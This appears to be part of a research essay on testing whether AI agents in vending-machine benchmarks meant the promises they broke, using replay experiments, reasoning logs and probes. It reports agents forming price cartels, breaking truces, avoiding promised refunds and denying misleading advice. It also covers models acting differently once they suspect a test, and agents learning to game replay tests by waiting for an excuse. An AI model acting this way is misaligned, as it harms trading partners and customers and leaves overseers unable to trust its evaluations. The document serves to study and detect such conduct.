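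Other models differ in how readily they make such deals. Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors into a cartel, according to the website Claude World. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, though less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion.

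By September 2026 the pattern had changed again. Andon Labs found no collusion by Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected it about thirty times. This is little evidence of whether these models keep their word, because they had joined no truces that they could break. GPT-6 Sol did sell stock that it had promised to pull, but neglect alone could explain that, because a vending machine keeps selling its stock until someone removes it.

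### Turning a truce into a test

Consider an invented truce of the same kind. All the dates, prices and counts in this example and the next are invented too. On day 30, an agent writes to its two rivals: "Agreed. I will not sell bottled water below $2.50 for the rest of the year." Both rivals make the same promise. On day 42, the agent cuts its price to $2.20. The tester first writes the promise down in a form that can be checked:

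- Parties: the agent owes this to both rivals.
- Action: it will not offer bottled water for less than $2.50.
- Conditions and exceptions: none stated.
- Period: from the sending of the email on day 30 to the end of day 365.
- Release: both rivals agree to end the truce, or either of them sells water below $2.50 first.
- Breach: the machine's records show a price below $2.50 before any release.

The second kind of release isn't in the email. But each agent made its promise in return for the other agents' promises, so all three would expect a rival's price cut to end the truce. The promise was not empty, because the agent sets its own prices and can keep the promise by not changing the price of water.

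The commitment point is the step just after the agent sent the email. In the solo version of the benchmark, the inbox refreshes overnight. If the Arena works the same way, no reply can reach the agent before day 31, so it does anything about water on the rest of day 30 without hearing from its rivals. If the agent wrote "go to $2.20 once they've raised theirs" in a note that evening, that would be strong evidence of a plan. The tester can look for such notes in replays that last only a few messages.

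Replaying the whole period of the promise would be expensive. Andon Labs puts the cost of a solo year with Opus 5.5 at $476. If a similar agent costs about the same and its cost is spread evenly over the year, 80 replays would cost about $35,000 if run to day 365, or about $2,100 if run for 20 days each. Before seeing any results, the tester sets the replay length at 20 days. The break rate is the share of replays in which the agent undercuts by day 50. An agent that holds until then might still undercut later.

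In the log, both rivals kept their price at $2.50 until day 42, so the tester scripts them to do so in every replay. Live rivals would be more realistic, but they might undercut the agreed price first and so release the agent from the truce. The tester would have to count those replays separately, and there might be more of them in one condition than in the other.

Between the promise and the breach, a supplier offered water on day 37 at $0.40 a bottle instead of the usual $0.80, and a cool week reduced sales. Both events happen again in the repeat condition. In the uneventful condition, the supplier charges its usual price and the weather is normal for the season. The tester writes ten versions of these ordinary weeks and runs four replays of each, for a total of 40, the same number as in the repeat condition.

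### When the later events make a large difference

In one possible result, the agent undercuts in 34 of 40 repeat replays and 6 of 40 uneventful ones. The break rates are 85 per cent (95 per cent interval about 71 to 93) and 15 per cent (about 7 to 29), a difference of 70 points, plus or minus 16. Sampling noise can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the breach depended mainly on something the agent learned after day 30.

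If the two rates are accurate, the probability that the breach in the logged run would have happened without the news is at most 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18 per cent.

To find out which event mattered, the tester runs the other two combinations.

| What the agent learns after promising | Truces broken, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Cheap water and a cool week | 34 |
| Cheap water only | 31 |
| Cool week only | 8 |
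| Neither | 6 |

The supplier's offer alone was nearly enough to make the agent break its promise. The tester then goes back to just before the promise and puts the offer in the agent's inbox. The agent promises to hold its price at $2.50 in 7 of 40 replays, proposes a lower minimum price in 21 and makes no promise in 12. Without the offer, it makes the original promise in 37 of 40. The agent therefore appears to consider its costs when deciding what to promise, as an agent that means to keep its word would.

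This was probably an honest change of mind, prompted by the offer. It was not admirable, because the agent broke its word for gain and could have asked its rivals to release it from its promise.

The same counts could occur if the agent's promise had a hidden condition, such as a plan to hold the price unless cheaper water became available. If an earlier email had announced a promotion, or if the agent searched for discounts on day 31, the tester should withdraw the finding that the agent honestly changed its mind.

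The tester should also check whether the six breaches in the uneventful condition cluster in one or two of the ten versions. If they are spread evenly, the agent has a modest tendency to break truces without a new reason.

### When the later events make almost no difference

Now suppose the agent undercuts in 34 of 40 repeat replays and 33 of 40 uneventful ones, a difference of 2.5 percentage points, plus or minus 16. The offer and the cool week were not the main cause of the breach, although they may have raised the break rate by as much as 19 points.

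This result counts against the agent, but it doesn't yet show that the promise was insincere. The agent may have planned to undercut all along. But it may also have lost its record of the truce when the software trimmed its context, or it may usually decide within a few days that price-fixing is illegal.

The timing of the breaches helps distinguish these explanations. If most of the 33 breaches fall between day 31 and day 33, when the rivals have just raised their prices and the email is still in the context, forgetting is unlikely. If they begin only after the email is no longer in the context, forgetting becomes the leading explanation. Reading what the agent wrote just before each price cut should show how often it mentioned the law.

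Suppose that 27 of the 33 breaches come by day 33, that the agent mentions the law in only two of them, and that it still breaches in 32 of 40 replays when the email is restored to its context. Forgetting and concern about the law then explain very little. Two explanations remain: the agent planned the breach on day 30, or it has a strong tendency to undercut once the chance arises.

The lock proposed for the toner agent works badly for a price truce. It tests whether an agent still promises when it can't break its word. But an agent whose machine can't charge less than $2.50 has a strong reason to want its rivals to hold at $2.50 too, so even an insincere agent would promise to keep the truce.

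A better check is to make 40 throwaway copies of the agent at the commitment point and ask each what it expects to charge for water on day 42. If 29 of them name a price below $2.50, right after promising not to go that low, the promise was probably insincere. If 38 answer "$2.50", they may only be repeating the promise, so the tester should report that the agent's truces can't be relied on but its sincerity is undecided.

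### A refund that never arrives

Vending-Bench agents often avoid paying refunds. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54 across six Arena games, and Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 refuses refunds and Grok 4.7 refuses most of them. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 ended its year with a note praising "Refund Avoidance" for saving hundreds of dollars.

The replay test applies to an unpaid refund only when the agent has told the customer that it will pay. Refusing a refund may be unfair, but it breaks no promise. In an invented case, a customer writes on day 150 that a bag of crisps was stale. The agent replies, "I'm sorry about that. I'll refund your $3 within the week," but has not sent the money by the end of day 157.

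Unlike the truce, this promise requires the agent to act, so a forgetful agent and a dishonest one leave the same record. An honest change of mind is less likely than in the truce, since few events in a week would give an agent with thousands of dollars a reason to withhold $3. The agent might have learned that the customer had already received the money, so the tester should check for that and confirm that the agent had a working way to pay.

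The most useful comparison is therefore between replays with and without a reminder. On day 154, the tester puts the customer's email and the agent's reply back into the context, without comment. In another set of replays, the tester restores an unrelated exchange of the same length instead. A new email from the customer asking where the money is would be a different test, because it adds the threat of a complaint. The table shows how two agents might behave.

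| Condition | Forgetful agent: refunds unpaid, out of 40 | Unwilling agent: refunds unpaid, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 36 | 36 |
| Uneventful | 35 | 35 |
| Uneventful, promise restored on day 154 | 5 | 33 |
| Uneventful, unrelated exchange restored | 34 | 35 |

The first two rows can't distinguish the agents. With the promise back in view, the first agent's rate of unpaid refunds falls to 12.5 per cent (interval about 5 to 26), while the unrelated exchange has almost no effect, so forgetting was the main cause of its breach. The second agent's rate stays at 82.5 per cent (interval about 68 to 91) even with the promise in view, so it was either insincere on day 150 or reliably decides later not to pay.

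Adding the reminder shows why the agent broke its promise, but doesn't establish that the promise was sincere. An agent that wrote a polite reply without planning anything might also pay when it sees the promise again, so the tester can also look at what the agent does in the first few steps after promising. An agent that intends to pay could send the money at once or set itself a reminder. If it does neither in most replays, and its instructions explain that old messages disappear from its context, it took little care to keep its word.

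### What the agent's reasoning adds

If the log includes the agent's private reasoning about the refund, much depends on when the agent wrote it.

| Invented entry in the log | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Day 150, before the reply: "Promise a refund so he doesn't complain, then ignore it." | The promise was insincere | Whether the agent usually forms this plan |
| Day 153: "I said I'd refund him, but $3 isn't worth the time. Skip it." | The agent remembered and chose not to pay | What it intended on day 150 |
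| Day 153: "That customer is owed $3", with no payment afterwards | The agent knew the refund was due | Why it didn't pay |
| Nothing about the refund after day 150 | Forgetting is possible | Whether the agent decided silently |

The second entry is the easiest to misread because it looks like a confession. It records a decision made on day 153, and an agent that fully meant to pay on day 150 could write exactly the same words after watching its expenses for three days. That change of mind would be shabby, but it wouldn't be evidence of a lie. The entry does rule out forgetting as the explanation for the logged breach up to that point.

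The third entry matters because this test applies only to promises. If the agent had never replied to the customer, it would still have withheld money it thought it owed, but it would not have made a promise to test.

To judge how much weight to give the second entry, the tester replays the agent 40 times from the step before it wrote that entry. If the agent decides not to pay in 37 runs, the decision was nearly settled by then. If it pays in 25, the logged decision was partly due to chance. Replays from day 150 then show how often the agent reaches such a decision. An agent that usually pays on the first day, and skips the refund only in the rare runs where it delays, is more likely to have been sincere.

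Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement in its logs as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time or the reasoning shows that the model made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid a supplier $1.35 per soda and thirteen steps later told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked the first supplier for but did not get.

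The same rule would leave some suspicious cases unresolved. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. Unless the model's context or notes still contained the original advice, its denial may not have been knowingly false.

Only half of the rule applies to promises. A tester can check a claimed soda price against an invoice in the context, but no such document exists for an intention. If the agent wrote nothing about the refund before promising it, the tester has to infer the agent's intention from what its replayed copies do.

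## What a replay cannot show, and how it can mislead

If a tester has a complete log, has edited the agent's history coherently and has run hundreds of replays, the break rates give a good picture of what this agent does after the point where the replays start. Inferring what it intended when it promised is harder to defend. Critics can challenge that inference in several ways, though most of the problems they raise leave traces in the data.

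### An agent can mean a promise that it nearly always breaks

If the toner agent undercuts in 95 of 100 uneventful replays, it has a strong disposition to break this promise. But an agent can have a disposition without knowing it, as Ayres and Klass's opium smoker does. A promise that runs against a 95 per cent tendency is probably a lie if agents know their own tendencies well, but it may be an honest mistake if they don't.

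*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well language models predict their own behaviour, using nine tests and twelve model set-ups from six companies. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, with a separate rate for each school or university subject. The models then predicted their own rates. The table shows the correlation between various predictions and the measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

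| Who predicts | What the predictor sees | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself | Its own measured record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, about it | The same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
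| The other models, each about itself, averaged | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

The models' estimates seem to have reflected something about how AI assistants behave, but almost nothing specific to the model making them. The estimates were also too favorable to the models themselves. Where a high rate was harmful, the rates they gave for themselves from a description were about 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general.

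"I will not sell below $40" is partly a prediction of what the speaker will do. These results make it plausible that an agent could write it without knowing that it nearly always sells for less. High break rates in both conditions are therefore weaker evidence of lying than they would be for a person who knows her own habits. This possible lack of self-knowledge is also a reason to discount a throwaway copy's answer that it expects to charge $40, since an agent that wrongly predicted its own behavior would give the same answer.

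The study measured whether models can tell which situations bring out a behaviour, not whether a model can foresee one of its own decisions. In the tests with long tasks, the models saw only the starting position, so some of their errors may reflect the difficulty of predicting a long interaction. The toner agent had the same difficulty on 1 March.

A plan from the original run is better evidence than a forecast from a copy, though it is also text that the model generated. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents move through grid worlds described in text. When they transplanted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another and forced the agent to act, the action followed the transplanted reasoning. Editing the model's hidden states gave much less control. A written plan may therefore steer an agent's next action, as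 an intention should, but the toner agent's plan would have to keep doing so for two weeks.

Preparatory acts avoid the problem of flattery because they are not the agent's descriptions of itself. They can also help date a plan. In each replay that ends in a breach, the tester notes the first step that makes sense only if the agent is going to undercut, such as drafting a $36 listing. If that step comes on 1 or 2 March in 80 of 95 such replays, the agent was probably already heading for a breach when it promised. If the first steps are scattered between 3 and 15 March, the agent more likely comes up with the idea anew in each replay.

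An agent may need no preparation to break a promise not to do something, so a lack of early steps is weak evidence that the promise was sincere. If the tester finds no recorded plan and no early preparation, they can say that this agent can't be relied on to keep this promise, but they should leave open whether it was sincere.

### Perhaps nothing was settled

A more radical objection is that on 1 March there was no intention to discover. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, make the case with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person in the first role picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot says it has thought of something but then generates each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot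 names one that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had chosen an object at the start.

Shanahan and his co-authors think the same is true of the character a chatbot plays. The text so far fits many characters, and the model continues as one of them. On this view, the message of 1 March fit both an honest trader and a schemer, and it was not yet settled which one the model was playing. They conclude that a chatbot can't literally deceive anyone on purpose, although it can play a character who does. They concede that the distinction starts to look moot when an agent's role-play has real effects, for example through email. The partner has 200 cartridges whether it dealt with a schemer or with a model playing one.

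Later experiments support the argument about the hidden object, at least for models that keep no private record. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. They then asked whether it was 1, 2, and so on, with a separate set of 200 runs for each number. If a model picked a number in every run and answered honestly, its rates of saying "yes" to the ten numbers would add up to about 1, even if its pick varied between runs. Eleven of the models nearly always said "no", so their totals were 0.05 or less.

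A total near 1 doesn't prove that a model had chosen a number. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty, so the result near 1 was probably a coincidence.

The same researchers also played a version of twenty questions with GPT-4o, asking up to 250 questions per game. The model avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5 per cent of games. When the researchers told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings of objects by size, weight and so on, that figure rose only to 27.5 per cent. Most of its contradictions must therefore have had some cause other than the lack of a hidden choice, which makes the first result weaker evidence of that lack.

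*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) used a design very close to a replay test. A model hosted a game of Hangman, picking a secret word while a player guessed its letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. They asked one copy to reveal the word, and asked each of the others whether the secret was a particular word that fitted everything said so far. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and no other. Four open-weight models each played 50 games per setup.

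| What the model kept between turns | Games passed |
|---|---|
| Only the public conversation | 2% to 12% |
| Its private reasoning as well | 82% to 98% |
| A short private note, rewritten every turn | 76% to 100% |

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that the first set-up can't work in general. Suppose two words fit the public conversation, and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. The rules require a different reply for each word. But if the model's only input is the public conversation, its probabilities for the next reply are the same whichever word it supposedly chose, so it can't be right in both cases.

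If the toner agent's software kept its private reasoning or its notes, a plan could have lasted from 1 March to 15 March. If it kept neither, an arbitrary choice could have survived only if the agent had left traces of it in its surroundings. Déletang and colleagues point out that agents often store information in the environment instead of in memory, and that an observer can't tell where it is stored without intervening. For example, a half-finished $36 listing in the shop's database could serve as a memory. To find out, the tester can delete the listing partway through a replay and check whether the agent still undercuts.

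Unlike a secret word, however, a plan to undercut usually isn't arbitrary. In Huang and colleagues' test, when GPT-4o did say "yes", the number was usually 7. A model that works out its choice again each time and always settles on 7 looks as if it remembered the number. Likewise, an agent that stands to gain a lot by undercutting may reach the same plan in every replay without having stored it. The lack of a stored plan therefore doesn't mean that the outcome was open.

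To find out when a model's decision forms, some researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the model's later choice from its hidden states. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that decisions in a different setting formed late in the reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a method without a probe, in which researchers cut off a model's reasoning after each step and have the model answer immediately, to find the step after which its answer is settled. The timing evidently varies with the model and the task, so a tester can't assume that an agent decides either before or after it writes its reasoning.

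A probe could also mislead a tester. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows that just before a model mentions a candidate answer, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write it. In several of the paper's experiments, probes at such points predicted the upcoming word far better than they predicted the model's final answer, although in one other setting they predicted the final answer better. A probe on the toner agent just before it wrote "$40" would probably find "$40", whatever the agent was going to charge later.

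An intermediate break rate, such as undercutting in 50 of 100 uneventful replays, means that the agent's state on 1 March, together with an ordinary month, left the outcome open. Either the agent had no settled plan, or it had a plan that it carries out unreliably. The rate does not mean that the agent was half insincere, or that there is a 50 per cent chance that it lied.

A second layer of replays can show when the outcome becomes settled. The tester takes 20 replays, stops each on 5 March, before any breach, and runs each onwards 20 times, which gives a separate break rate for each branch.

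| Break rates of the 20 branches | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Near 0% in about half, near 100% in the rest | Something in the first few days settled the matter, differently in different runs |
| Near 50% in nearly all | Nothing was settled by 5 March |
| Anything in between | Some branches were leaning one way |

In the first two cases, nothing had settled the outcome when the agent promised, although the promise still bound it.

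### The agent may notice that it is being replayed

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it concludes that no real person will lose money.

It can be hard to rule out that a model recognised the test. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, several frontier models behaved almost identically in every situation of the tests that involved long tasks, which left nothing to predict. They warn that their controls could not detect whether the models had recognised the tests, so a uniformly clean record might reflect recognition rather than a good disposition. Those tests were public, and a model may have seen them described in its training data. A replay is less familiar because everything up to the commitment point really happened. The signs of a test come afterwards, such as customers who all write in the same style or a supplier's website that never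 loads.

If the agent recognises both conditions as tests and behaves well in each, the tester gets low break rates and may conclude that the logged breach was a fluke. The warning sign is that the original agent broke the promise but its replays hardly ever do. If the replays break it 3 per cent of the time, the logged breach could have been a 1-in-33 event, but the tester should also consider that the agent behaved differently in the replays because it knew it was being tested.

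A replay can mislead more when only one condition looks artificial than when both do. The repeat condition contains real emails, while someone had to invent the ordinary month. If the agent recognises the invented month and holds its price only there, it produces the same gap that suggests an honest change of mind. To check for this, the tester can show people excerpts from both conditions and ask which is real. If they can tell, the agent may be able to as well. Rewriting the real emails in the style of the invented ones makes the conditions more alike, but it also makes the repeat condition less realistic.

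The tester can also measure how much recognising a test would change the agent's behaviour, by running one set of replays unchanged and another with an obvious label such as "simulation" in the tool results. If the agent undercuts in 80 per cent of the first set and 78 per cent of the second, it behaves much the same whether or not it suspects a test. If the label cuts the rate to 15 per cent, the tester shouldn't trust a low rate in any condition.

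Reading the agent's reasoning is less reliable. If an agent writes "this looks like a test", that is useful evidence that it suspected one, but the absence of such a remark is little evidence that it didn't. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when reasoning models had demonstrably used a hint, they mentioned it only 25 to 39 per cent of the time.

Edits to the agent's own history could also reveal the test, but the evidence here is more encouraging. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from a different decision into their agents' context, the agents acted on it. Esakkiraja and colleagues changed models' hidden states to push them towards or away from calling a tool, which reversed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the decision changed, the model often justified the new choice in its reasoning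 instead of resisting it. Neither result directly measures whether a model noticed the change, but both suggest that models often carry on from an altered state as if it were their own. The tester should therefore give little weight to any explanation that the agent writes after an edit, since the agent may be defending a decision that the tester caused.

### An agent could learn to wait for an excuse

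If a developer uses replay tests in training and penalises agents that break promises in the uneventful condition, the penalty discourages breaking a promise without news, but not after news. An agent could learn to pass the test by holding its price until something happens that makes a price cut look reasonable. This argument rests on incentives rather than an experimental result, but Esakkiraja and colleagues showed experimentally that models can write justifications for decisions that had other causes.

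Such an agent could get a perfect score and still do a great deal of damage. Suppose that in nine months out of ten, a shop gets news that could pass for a reason to cut prices. An agent that undercuts after any such news, and never otherwise, has a break rate of zero in the uneventful condition but breaks 90 per cent of its promises in practice. To detect this, the tester can report the break rate over a realistic mixture of months alongside the two usual figures.

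An agent that responds to news and an agent that uses it as an excuse should also react differently when the news changes.

| Change to the replays | The discount really changed the agent's mind | The discount was an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| The discount shrinks from 20 per cent to 1 | Far fewer breaches | About as many |
| Irrelevant news replaces it, such as a new invoice format | Almost no breaches | Breaches continue if the agent can make the news sound relevant |
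| The supplier makes the offer confidential, so the agent can't mention it | About as many breaches | Fewer breaches |

The last change is the most useful, because it leaves the money the same and removes only the agent's ability to explain itself. But an honest agent may also hesitate to break its word if it can't tell its partner why.

Training could teach an agent to pass these checks too, so a developer should have someone else choose some kinds of news to keep out of training. The scoring of written reasoning needs the same care. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, by Shi and colleagues, counted words such as "reconsidering" as implicit awareness of breaking a promise and words such as "betray" as explicit awareness. That distinction is sensible for models that have not been exposed to the scale, but using it as a training signal would reward an agent for choosing milder words.

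### The tester's model can decide the verdict

The causal definitions of intention and deception apply to a model of the situation, with particular variables, alternatives and payoffs. A language model does not come with one, so the tester has to supply it. Ward and colleagues say that their method for judging intentions from behaviour requires the observer's causal model to match the agent's own, and that it is unclear how far language models use causal models in the way their theory assumes.

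The schemer in the toner case shows how much can depend on this. It counted as intending the order because promising was worth 9 to it, while staying silent with the order guaranteed was worth 10. Suppose the partner had asked for the promise, and training had given the agent a tendency to agree to requests. The tester represents this tendency as 3 extra points for agreeing, so promising is now worth 12. The tester could reasonably draw the tendency in two ways.

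| The tester's model | Promise | Silence, with the stated outcomes guaranteed | Did the agent intend the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cares only about profit | 9 | 10 (order) | Yes |
| Agreeing is worth 3 points in itself | 12 | 10 (order) | No |
| The partner's approval is a separate outcome, worth 3 points | 12 | 13 (order and approval) | Yes |

In the second row, guaranteeing the order does not make silence as good as promising, so under the definition the agent did not promise for the sake of the order. In the third row, only the order and the approval together explain the promise, so the agent intended both. The agent, its message and its later price cut are the same in every row.

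A further experiment can sometimes distinguish between the models. If the tester guarantees only the order, the agents in the second and third rows both still promise. If the agent also learns before promising that its partner will be just as pleased without a promise, only the agent in the second row still promises.

Leaving out a variable causes similar trouble. Déletang and colleagues trained two agents to collect a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze, and both did so at least 98 per cent of the time. During one agent's training, the reward's position had always matched the type of floor. When the researchers moved the reward without changing the floor, that agent went to the correct end only about half the time, because it had been following the floor. The other agent still almost never missed. A supplier's email offering a discount can mislead a tester in the same way, because it also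 gives the agent an occasion to think about prices.

This objection applies much more to verdicts about intention and deception than to break rates, which don't depend on anyone's guess about payoffs. Testers can address it by writing down two or three reasonable models before the test and reporting the verdict under each. If the verdicts differ and no further experiment can decide between the models, the tester cannot report a finding about intention.

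### What each use of a verdict should require

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose that one in ten of the broken promises a tester examines was insincere, and that the tester's criteria flag 90 per cent of the insincere promises and 15 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 broken promises, the tester correctly labels 90 insincere and wrongly labels 135, so 60 per cent of the accusations are false. Stricter criteria might flag only half of the insincere promises and 1 per cent of the others. The tester would then make 50 correct accusations and 9 false ones, but miss 50 insincere promises instead of 10.

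Which criteria are better depends on what happens after the verdict. Cano Córdoba made the same point about thresholds when he tied them to the legal standard of proof.

| Use | The most costly mistake | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Research comparing models | An error that affects one model more than another | Many different promises, the same conditions for every model, a measure of how much each reacts to signs of a test, and published counts |
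| Incident review | A fix for the wrong problem | The repeat and uneventful conditions, a reminder condition, and a check that the agent could have kept the promise |
| A sanction for lying | Punishing an honest party | A large and repeatable result, evidence from the time of the promise, an experiment that starts before it, and a second tester |

Researchers can tolerate mistakes about single promises, which partly cancel out over hundreds of cases, but not a bias that differs between models. If one model detects that the months in a replay are simulated and another doesn't, the first will look more honest however many promises the researchers collect.

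An incident review often doesn't need to determine whether the agent was sincere. If the owner of the toner shop wants to prevent another breach, software that blocks prices below $40 until the end of the month will work whether the agent schemed, forgot or changed its mind. A reminder will help only if it forgot. When the cause remains uncertain, the reviewer should choose a remedy that works for every explanation the replays haven't ruled out. If the reviewer suspected the agent wrongly, the only harm is a little lost flexibility.

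Sanctions are different because they fall on people or companies. The partner can claim compensation for the breach without proving that anyone lied. Accusing the first agent's owner of fraud, or publicly finding that a developer's model makes insincere promises, requires much more evidence. High break rates in both conditions are not enough, because an agent may not know its own tendencies. The tester should also have at least one of the following: a plan written before the promise, early preparations for the breach in most replays, or a result from before the promise, such as the agent no longer promising once it can't break its word. The accused side should get the full record and be able to propose its own conditions, since it may know of an event the tester left out. If the evidence falls short, the verdict should be that insincerity was not shown. Declaring the promise sincere would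 be a separate claim, and a mistaken one could do harm because the partner may rely on the agent again.

A sanction against a whole model, such as barring it from making deals, also needs evidence from more than one stage of its work. In Shi and colleagues' repeated games, Claude Opus 4.6 agents playing the Diner's Dilemma broke all their announcements in the first round. They broke 6 per cent in the second round, after seeing the results, and between 12 and 28 per cent in later rounds. A tester who replayed only the first round would have barred a model that mostly kept its word afterwards, while a tester who replayed only the second would have missed how it treats new partners.
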